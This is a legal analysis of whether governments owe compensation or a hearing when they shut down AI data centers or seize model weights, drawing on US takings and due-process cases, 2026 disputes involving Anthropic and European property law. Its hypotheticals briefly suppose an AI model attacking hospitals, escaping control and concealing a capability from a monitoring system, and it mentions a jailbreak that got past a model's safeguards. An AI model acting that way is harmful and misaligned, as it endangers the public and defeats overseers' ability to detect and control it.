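Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate during 1918 at less than the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for that year and told it not to honor the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. The Court accepted that a contract is property, but held that the government had taken the steel and only ended the contract. The government had not replaced Omnia as the buyer, and it owed the steelmaker compensation under the Constitution rather than the contract price. The justices also worried about how many claims would follow if every buyer with a broken contract could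 sue.

A customer has a weaker claim to payment after an AI shutdown than Omnia had, because the government wanted the steel that Omnia had bought, while officials who shut down a dangerous model do not want its services.

The Court later found limits to this rule. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government took over a buyer's contract for a ship still under construction, and so got the ship early and at the buyer's lower contract price. The Court held that the government had to pay for the value of the buyer's contract rights. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government requisitioned hydroelectric power at Niagara Falls during the First World War and let other companies use it for war work. The Court awarded compensation to a company whose lease gave it a right to that power.

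Those cases would matter if officials occupied a data center and used it. A company that had leased particular racks could argue that the government had taken its lease if an agency ran its own systems on them. An ordinary subscriber to a chatbot has no right to any particular machine, so Omnia would govern its claim.

In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a tenant has no claim to payment if its lease ends automatically when the government condemns the building. Commercial leases often contain such a clause, so a developer that puts $2 billion of servers in someone else's building has good reason to check its lease for one.

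Suing the supplier may not help customers either. Many service contracts excuse a supplier that stops service because of a government order, so customers would probably bear much of the total loss.

### Where the money comes from

The federal government can be sued only if it consents, as the Federal Circuit repeated in *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026). For most takings claims, the Tucker Act provides that consent and sends claims above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. An owner generally has six years to file.

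If the owner wins, or settles with the Justice Department, the money normally comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956 to pay court awards when no other source is available. The fund has no spending cap, and Congress doesn't have to vote on each payment. Agencies must repay the fund for some kinds of award, including those in contract disputes and employment discrimination cases, but not normally for takings. A department that wrongly closed a data center could therefore cost the Treasury $72 million without paying anything from its own budget.

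An agency that starts formal condemnation proceedings generally has to pay the compensation from its own funds, while one that waits to be sued does not. This is odd because the more careful agency bears the expense. A later section considers whether liability for compensation affects what officials do.

State and local governments have nothing like this. An owner can sue a city or county for a taking in federal court, and the city or county would have to pay any award from its own taxes, reserves or insurance. For a rural county such as Hill County, Texas, an award of even $34 million could be ruinous. States have more protection because they can usually keep claims for money out of federal court. An owner would normally sue a state in state court, under the state constitution, and might then have to wait for the legislature to fund the award.

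Owners may also get different results when they challenge similar measures. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed landlords' lawsuit over pandemic eviction bans imposed by Washington state and some of its cities, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. The judge said that appeals courts had generally not treated landlord-tenant rules as physical takings. Landlords suing the federal government over its own eviction ban have done much better.

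### When an unlawful order can still be a taking

An emergency shutdown might turn out to be unlawful, since officials acting in a hurry could misread a new statute or stretch an old one. That can weaken the owner's claim for money, because the government is liable for a taking only if the act was "authorized". The Federal Circuit explained what that means in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the landlords' case over the federal eviction ban.

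The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, imposed the eviction ban in September 2020. The Supreme Court ended it in August 2021, saying that landlords were almost certain to prove that the CDC had no power to impose it. Landlords had sued for compensation the month before. The government argued that it owed them nothing because the CDC's order was unauthorized, and the Court of Federal Claims agreed.

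The Federal Circuit reversed that decision, two to one. It held that an unlawful act can still be authorized for this purpose if officials were doing their normal job and trying in good faith to carry out a law. The CDC's job was to stop disease from spreading between states, it had sincerely believed the law allowed the ban, and Congress had extended the ban by a month. The government would escape liability only if the officials had gone outside their normal duties or acted against a clear instruction from Congress.

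In dissent, Judge Dyk argued that an agency that exceeds its statutory authority cannot commit public money, because only Congress can do that. On this view, an owner's remedy is an injunction. According to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an account published by a landlords' association, he warned that the landlords' claims might exceed $50 billion. The full court voted seven to three against rehearing the case in June 2025, and the government let its deadline to seek Supreme Court review pass that November.

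By May 2026 the two sides were discussing a settlement. A lawyer for the landlords told Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, that he expected about $1 billion for roughly 1,800 claimants, an average of about $550,000 each. The two sides still disagreed about how long the ban had effectively lasted, because court backlogs kept landlords from evicting anyone for months after it ended. A data-center owner could have a similar dispute if its site needed weeks of inspections before restarting.

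Darby would probably apply if a Secretary closed a data center under an AI safety law and a court later found that the Secretary had read the law too broadly. The dissent's rule would be much worse for owners, because a company might lose a month's rent, prove that the order was illegal and still get nothing for the time already lost.

The precedents discussed in *Darby* also show how an owner's claim could fail. In one, an Army general took a company's property before the Secretary of War, who alone had the power to take it, gave his approval. The government was not liable for the period before that approval. If a shutdown law gave the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security and a regional official acted first, the owner might get no compensation for the days before the Secretary signed the order.

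In *Sun Oil Co. v. United States* (1978), a statute allowed a certain act only in a war or special national emergency. There was neither, so the act was unauthorized. An AI law might similarly allow shutdowns only after a defined kind of incident. If officials honestly but wrongly believed that such an incident had happened, the owner would rely on the good-faith reasoning in *Darby*, and the government would say that the officials had not met a condition set by Congress. The court in *Darby* did not have to settle that question. A court that did would probably look at how clearly Congress had written the condition.

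### Statutes that settle payment in advance

Congress can avoid some of this litigation by stating in the law who gets paid and how. Several older emergency laws do so, but Congress wrote them for radio stations, factories and power plants, and mostly to keep those facilities running.

| Law | What officials can do | Who pays | Fit with an AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606 | Close or take over communications facilities in a war and some other emergencies | The Treasury, for use or control | Possible, if a data center counts as such a facility |
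| Selective Service Act | Take over the plant of a company that refuses a military order | The Treasury, including rent | Poor, because the aim is production |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies give priority to government orders | The buyer, through the contract price | Poor for a closure, better for obtaining a model |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Direct the supply of electricity in a shortage | Mostly electricity customers | Poor, because it concerns energy shortages |

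The Communications Act comes closest to granting a shutdown power. It allows the President to close facilities for wire communication and remove their equipment, but only during a war or threat of war. The power over radio stations also covers a public disaster or other national emergency. A data center sends and receives a lot of traffic by cable, so the government could argue that it is a wire communication facility. Its owner would reply that it is mainly used for computing and that the law was written for telephone and telegraph networks.

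This statute also has a useful method of payment. The President determines the just compensation, and an owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it immediately and can sue for more. If the President set our middle figure of $72 million, the developer would receive $54 million while it sued. But the statute provides for compensation when the government takes "use or control" of a facility, and does not clearly provide for any when the government closes one. If officials only shut down a data center, its owner might be no better off than the gold-mine owners.

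The Selective Service Act similarly favors production. The President may order goods for the armed forces and, if a producer refuses, take possession of its plant and run it. The government must then pay fair compensation, including rent. Officials could conceivably use this law to run a data center for the military, but it gives them no obvious power to shut one down.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms, according to an analysis by law professor Alan Rozenshtein excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the likely basis was Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders, and that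 those powers were an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. They fit a shutdown even less well. The Act once included a separate power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Title I may also no longer be in force. Congress had set most of the Act's powers to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. A House bill would extend the powers for five years, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the President signed a stopgap law in early September that funds federal agencies until December 11. That law's title includes the word "Extensions,"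 but this does not establish that it renewed the Defense Production Act. An agency that wanted to rely on Title I now would first have to show that Congress had renewed it.

A permanent provision of the Act bars customers from suing a company for damages when it breaks a contract to obey a government order. A shutdown law with the same protection would make developers more willing to comply, but it would shift more of the cost onto customers, who can already recover little from the government under Omnia.

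### The Energy Department's orders to data centers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the only one of these four powers that the government used repeatedly on data centers in 2026. It lets the Secretary of Energy direct the generation and delivery of electricity during a shortage.

The Department of Energy gave PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, authority over data centers' backup generators in late January, according to its summary, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). It did so again during a hot spell in May, when PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve. The May order, *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), let PJM tell data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators for up to three days, but only as a last resort, when PJM was about to cut power to ordinary customers or had already reached the alert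 level at which it could. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centers, water treatment plants and similar facilities.

Another order covered early July. PJM came close to using it on the evening of July 2, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the authority to July 7. The department issued another order in mid-July. Grid operators in Florida did use backup generation in February, under separate orders, during unusually cold weather, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

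Neither the May order nor the early July one set a price or provided Treasury money. Both directed the affected companies to file any electricity rate changes they needed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and stated that the companies could recover their costs through rates. If the companies cannot agree on terms, the statute lets the commission decide what one should pay another. So the data-center owner buys the fuel first, and electricity customers may reimburse the owner later.

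That works fairly well when the bill is small. If diesel power costs $300 per megawatt-hour and grid power $70, running our 100-megawatt site on its generators for ten hours would cost an extra $230,000. Our middle estimate for a 30-day closure is more than 300 times as much. Charging households for an AI shutdown would also be hard to justify, because they benefit directly from keeping the grid running, while the people who benefit from stopping a dangerous model may live in other states or countries. If Congress wanted owners to be paid after an AI shutdown, it would probably have to use general taxes or a fund that AI developers paid into beforehand.

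## What hearing is owed, and can a court halt the order?

If a statute authorizes a shutdown and the danger is urgent, officials can probably close a data center first and hear the owner's objections a few days later. A court is unlikely to halt the order just because it might be a taking. The owner has a better chance if it can show that officials had no legal power to issue the order or never gave the owner a fair chance to respond.

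### Why a takings claim rarely stops an order

The Takings Clause only requires the government to pay for what it takes. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, that an owner cannot get an injunction against a taking the law authorizes if it can sue for compensation afterward. Owners can nearly always sue the federal government for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court opened the federal courts to takings claims against local governments, but added that judges should not normally block the government's action where the owner can get compensation later.

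Courts sometimes make exceptions. The First Circuit blocked the Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients instead of leaving the companies to sue for money. But a developer could hardly count on similar treatment during an emergency.

### Did officials have the power to give the order?

The leading case on orders issued without legal authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute gave Truman that power, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. The steel companies won an injunction, and the Supreme Court upheld it, six to three, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

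The government had argued that the companies should wait and sue for compensation. The Court disagreed, partly because earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. *Darby*, the eviction-ban case, has since reduced that doubt. But an owner can still seek an injunction by arguing that officials lacked the power to act, because offering compensation does not give them that power.

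Later courts have often followed Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the act, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. If Congress voted down the shutdown bills now before it, a president who ordered a data center closed anyway would be in much the same position as Truman.

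Officials would more likely rely on an old statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, as the CDC did when it used a disease-control law to stop evictions. The eviction ban lasted almost a year before the Supreme Court ended it, so a 30-day closure could be over before a court stopped it.

Even a new shutdown law might not authorize everything officials want to do. The AI Kill Switch Act (text of July 13, 2026) lists steps that an order may include, but the list doesn't include closing a building or removing the weights, and officials do both in our hypothetical case. The government would point out that the words "may include" suggest the list is incomplete. The developer would reply that the bill requires it to preserve the weights, which makes little sense if officials can take them, and that an order must be proportionate to the incident. The developer seems to have the better reading.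 A court might therefore block the seizure and let the developer restart its harmless models, while leaving the dangerous one switched off.

### When can officials act first and listen later?

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Courts usually use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process an owner is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. It ruled against Eldridge, noting that he had been able to respond in writing before the payments stopped and would have received back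 payments if he had won a later hearing.

In at least one respect, a developer has more to lose from a mistake than Eldridge did. Our middle estimate of a fair rent for the 30-day closure was $72 million, and the developer would probably never recover that money, because the closure is probably not a taking. This is a reason for officials to take more care before ordering a closure. But if the model is attacking hospitals, a week's delay could lead to deaths.

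Much would depend on whether a quick exchange with the owner could prevent a mistake. A phone call to the colocation operator might reveal that the model is running in a different building, and it would delay the order by only a few minutes. Officials would find it hard to justify skipping such a call unless they had reason to think the operator would warn whoever was running the model.

The Supreme Court has long accepted that some dangers are too urgent for the government to wait for a hearing before acting. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry had gone bad and demanded that the company storing them hand them over to be destroyed. The company argued that it should get a hearing first, since the poultry could safely stay in cold storage until someone decided whether it was fit to eat. The Court ruled for the city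 because the owner could sue afterward and recover its loss if the food had been sound.

A developer could make the warehouse's argument about its weights, since a file on a disconnected drive harms nobody while a judge considers the case. The 1908 decision suggests that a court might let the legislature decide whether to wait for a hearing. But the 1908 court also assumed that an owner could later recover damages from officials who made a mistake. Winning damages from federal officials personally is now very difficult, so a prompt hearing matters more than it did then.

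*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is closer to a data-center shutdown. A 1977 federal law required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a surface coal mine immediately if inspectors found a violation or condition that put the public in immediate danger or would probably cause serious environmental harm very soon. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. If the Secretary refused, the operator could go to court. The trial judge thought the criteria were too subjective and five days was too long. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points and upheld the law.

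The mining law also has a protection that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. A closure order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine, so they cannot keep a mine closed indefinitely by doing nothing.

These cases support an immediate shutdown while a model is attacking hospitals. They give much less support to a shutdown based on a forecast that a model will escape within months, because officials would have time to send the developer their evidence and read its reply. But if Congress paused all training, no developer would be entitled to an individual hearing, because courts have held since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that a legislature can make a general rule without hearing everyone it affects.

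Seizing the weights needs a separate justification, because it happens after the closure has ended the immediate danger. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), a drug case, the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without a prior hearing because its owner might otherwise have moved or hidden it. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), also a drug case, the Court did not allow this for a house, which cannot be moved. Model weights are even easier to hide than a yacht, since anyone with access can copy them in secret. The government would therefore have a good reason to seize them without warning if it distrusted the people holding them. That reason would be weak if the developer had cooperated throughout the closure, and officials should then hear the developer before taking its last copy.

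### What national security does not excuse

An AI shutdown would often involve secret evidence. The most important case on what officials must still disclose is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered the company, which had not been shown the evidence, to sell the projects and remove what it had installed.

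The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Officials could keep classified evidence secret, but they had to tell Ralls what they were doing, show it the unclassified evidence they relied on, and let it respond. The court also rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying the projects without first asking for clearance. That ruling would help a developer that had released a model without seeking the government's approval.

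Ralls won a fairer procedure but did not get its wind farms back. The court left the president free to reach the same decision again, and the company settled with the government in 2015. So an owner that wants to restart quickly would usually rather prove that officials lacked authority, because a judge who finds only that the process was unfair might order a proper hearing while the site stays closed.

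### The June 2026 directive

The federal government has already caused one company to withdraw AI models worldwide. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own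 foreign-national employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and said that they had offered only verbal evidence. The company said that a demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

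The administration gave a very different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. He believed the flaw could help someone operate a cyberweapon. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

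Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government restored access in stages, letting some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifting the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying part of the original report, which came from researchers at Amazon.

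Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and more joint research. The department dropped its license requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The two sides settled the matter by negotiation, and no neutral decision-maker ruled on whether the jailbreak had been dangerous. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

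Whether the process was adequate depends partly on whose account is right. If Sacks is correct, Anthropic had an informal warning and a chance to respond before the letter arrived. If the company received only verbal evidence and an unexplained order, the procedure fell short of what *Ralls* requires, unless the danger was too urgent for the government to wait.

Anthropic would have faced several obstacles if it had sued. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The government could also have argued that it never ordered a worldwide shutdown, since the letter covered only foreign nationals and the company chose how to comply.

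The company's best argument would probably have been that the department lacked authority. The legal basis was not public when Rozenshtein wrote, but he thought officials had most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company. The export rules plainly cover sending model weights abroad, but it is much less clear that they cover a foreigner typing questions into a model on an American server. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

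### Two courts disagree about Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the June letter arrived, Anthropic had been fighting the government in court for three months over a different measure. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had failed to persuade the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the company was a "supply chain risk".

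The dispute has produced the most recent rulings on when national security lets officials punish or exclude an American AI company before hearing from it, though it is an imperfect guide to a data-center closure because it didn't involve shutting down any machines. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so the company had to sue in two courts.

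Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applied the *Mathews* test and found that officials should have heard the company first. The government's case rested on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable its software or change its behavior during a military operation. Uncontradicted evidence from the company showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. Officials could have learned this by asking beforehand.

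Lin also found no urgency that would excuse the lack of notice, and no need for secrecy, since the government had put its entire record on the public docket. She relied on *Ralls* and on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about a firm the government had labeled a "Chinese military company". Under those cases, officials who skip a prior hearing must show why they could not wait in that particular case, and a general appeal to national security is not enough.

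Her ruling protected Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for government work, but she did not decide whether the company had also lost property. A data-center owner would more easily show a protected property interest, because a closure order directly restricts the use of its building or machines.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, 2–1, on September 25, 2026. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas held that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company about the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. The statute normally requires notice first, but officials can delay notice for an urgent national security interest. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson dissented only on the statute's meaning of "supply chain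 risk," not on due process. CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic. The two courts also split on free speech.

The rulings can be partly reconciled because the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under its own statute, while Lin also considered the orders of February 27, which gave the company no way to object within the government, even after they were issued. But the rulings seem to conflict on how readily a court should accept a claim of urgency. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If it could tolerate the software for that long, it is hard to see why it couldn't have spent a week hearing the company's side.

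On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

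The D.C. Circuit's decision matters more for a future shutdown, because the AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to the same court. If the ruling stands, the government will cite it to defend almost any order followed by prompt notice and a chance to object.

### How quickly could a court act?

An owner's right to sue may be of little use if the closure ends before a judge can rule. The table compares the events of 2026 with the longest time the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security to answer.

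| Event | Days |
|---|---|
| Secretary's answer under the AI Kill Switch Act, at the latest | 7 after the order |
| California court temporarily blocks the Pentagon's measures | 17 after the lawsuit |
| Fable 5 returns to the public | 19 after the June letter |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation during the case | 28 after the request |
| California court's final ruling | 171 after the lawsuit |
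| D.C. Circuit's ruling | 200 after the petition |

The D.C. Circuit took 200 days even though it had agreed to speed up the case. A developer facing a 30-day closure would therefore need a temporary order suspending the shutdown while the court considered the case. If the court took as long to rule on that request as it did on Anthropic's, it would answer two days before the closure ended.

A court would probably not halt the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict and left the designation in force. A developer's loss of a month's income would also be financial, while the government would be warning of attacks on hospitals. Few judges would want to restart the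 machines after only a few days' reading. A developer would have a better chance with a narrow request, such as permission to run its harmless models on separate servers.

### Two designs for a shutdown law

Congress could decide much of this in advance. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown alone, while a draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge first.

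Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before declaring a covered incident and issuing an order. This could take less than an hour. The five-day limit for answering a developer's petition matches the one in the mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel*, so the basic design is probably constitutional.

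The bill's details protect owners less well than the mining law does. Silence from the Secretary counts as a refusal, so the developer may never learn why it lost. The bill does not require officials to share their evidence, although a court would probably read *Ralls* to require them to share at least the unclassified part. The developer would have to prepare its petition in the same two days its engineers were trying to contain the model. The order has no expiry date, so it could stay in force until the Secretary withdrew it or the D.C. Circuit overturned it.

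Another weakness is that only the company that received the order could use these procedures. In our hypothetical case, the developer could petition, but the operator that owns the building could not. If an order reached the operator's property, the operator would have to bring its own constitutional claim, without a clear route or deadline.

The bill protects developers from a shutdown based only on a forecast, because it requires that an incident has already happened. But some of the listed incidents involve little or no harm. If a model concealed a capability from a monitoring system, for example, that would qualify even if nobody suffered a loss. The developer's main defense would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate.

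Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October 2026, after the company had circulated it privately in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A neutral judge would therefore examine the evidence before the owner lost anything. In June, for example, a judge might have asked whether weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report.

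Going to court before a shutdown need not take long, because federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is great enough. Even that delay would matter if a model were spreading in the meantime, and the government might struggle to explain classified or highly technical evidence to a judge on such short notice.

The demanding standard could be a bigger problem than the delay, because the government could fail to meet it however quickly the court acted. If a model had hacked three hospitals, a judge might find the harm serious but not catastrophic. If testers expected a model to escape within months, the threat might be catastrophic but not imminent. Anthropic has an interest in a high standard because it would be subject to the law. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and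 the company has promised to rewrite a part that would override some state laws.

A better design might combine the two by letting officials order a shutdown at once but ending the order after three days unless a judge extended it. At our middle estimate of $72 million for 30 days, a mistaken three-day closure would cost about $7 million, compared with about $17 million for the seven days a developer might wait under the House bill. The judge could also apply a lower standard than imminent catastrophe, since the owner would have had a chance to answer the evidence by then.

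California has not yet chosen a design. The recommendations the state published on November 18, 2026, would combine the shutdown power with a duty on companies to have verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to the Bureau of AI. They would also let the state limit how far AI systems improve themselves. The governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January. In *Hodel*, the Supreme Court upheld the mining law partly because its criteria were specific enough, so the recommendations should define an emergency.

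Owners would also have different remedies against a California order than against a federal one. States can usually keep claims for money out of federal court, but a federal judge can order state officials to stop violating the Constitution. A developer with servers in California might therefore find it easier to get a federal court to halt an unfair shutdown than to make the state pay for it.

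## When does the European Convention require payment for a shutdown?

A European government would probably owe nothing for the 30-day closure in our hypothetical case, but it would normally have to pay if it permanently kept the last copy of the weights. American law leads to much the same results using a different test. An American court decides whether there has been a taking, and if there has, the government must pay. Judges applying A1P1, the Convention's property guarantee, consider whether the state treated the owner fairly overall, with lack of payment as one factor.

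### Three rules and five questions

The first paragraph of A1P1 protects the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions and forbids depriving anyone of them except in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. The second preserves the state's right to control the use of property "in accordance with the general interest".

In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights found three rules in Article 1 of Protocol No. 1. The first protects peaceful enjoyment of property in general, the second covers deprivation, meaning loss of ownership, and the third covers control of use. Sweden's government had permitted the city of Stockholm to expropriate two properties, and new construction on them was banned in the meantime. The permits lasted 23 years for one property and eight for the other, and the city never used them. The owners had not lost their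 properties, so the court applied the general rule to the permits. It still found a violation, because each owner had carried "an individual and excessive burden" with no way to get the period shortened or to claim compensation.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), which the court's staff prepared and which does not bind the judges, explains how they now work through a case:

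1. Does the owner have a possession?
2. Did the state interfere with it, and was that a deprivation, a control of use or something else?
3. Was the interference lawful?
4. Did it serve the public or general interest?
5. Did it strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's?

Governments rarely lose on the public interest, because the judges accept a legislature's view of it unless that view is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Stopping an AI model from attacking hospitals would easily meet that standard. Lawfulness is a stricter test, because a vague or arbitrary law can fail it. A government that fails it normally loses before the judges consider fairness. We again assume for now that a clear statute authorizes both the closure and the seizure. Most disputes then depend on the fair-balance test.

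### What in a data center is a possession?

"Possession" has its own meaning under the Convention, independent of national law. Land, buildings and servers plainly qualify. Leases can qualify too, so a developer that rents its building may hold a possession in its own right. The European Court of Human Rights also treats a license to run a business as a possession, which would matter if a government licensed AI developers and then withdrew a license. A clientele that professionals have built up through their own work can also qualify, and a cloud company might argue that its customer base is similar.

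Expected income counts as property only if the owner has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2000), a firearms distributor complained that Britain's compensation scheme for its handgun ban did not cover the damage to its business. The Strasbourg court rejected the complaint, in part because a business's future income is not an existing possession. Our developer could not treat a month of lost sales as property in its own right. But the judges would still consider the loss when deciding how heavy a burden the closure had placed on the developer's servers and lease.

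A company that only hopes to build a data center may have no possession. In *UAB Ambercore DC and UAB Arcus Novus v. Lithuania* (2023), Lithuania had refused two companies a building permit for a data center on national security grounds. The court found that they had no "legitimate expectation" of getting the permit, so A1P1 did not protect them. RCM Hill, the developer that sued the Texas county, would have had a better case than these companies because it held land contracts and the county had told it by letter that it needed no building permit.

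A developer's shareholders generally cannot sue over a measure aimed at the company, even if it ruins the value of their shares. The company has to bring the claim itself unless it is so small or closely held that it and its owners are effectively the same, or suing is practically impossible.

### Are weights a possession?

Model weights probably count as a possession, though the Strasbourg court has not decided the point. The closest leading case is *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007), about the American brewer's attempt to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal. The Court held that A1P1 covers intellectual property and that even an application to register a trade mark is a possession, though the company lost on other grounds. For non-physical assets, the Court considers in particular whether the asset carries financial rights and so has economic value, according to its guide.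 It has applied A1P1 to patents, copyright and internet domain names.

A developer that sells access to a secret model can easily show that the model has economic value. Copyright and patent law fit model weights badly, but this would be less of a problem for the developer than it would be in the United States, because an interest can be a possession under A1P1 even if national law does not call it property. The developer must still show some basis in national law for its claim, which in most of Europe would probably be trade secret law.

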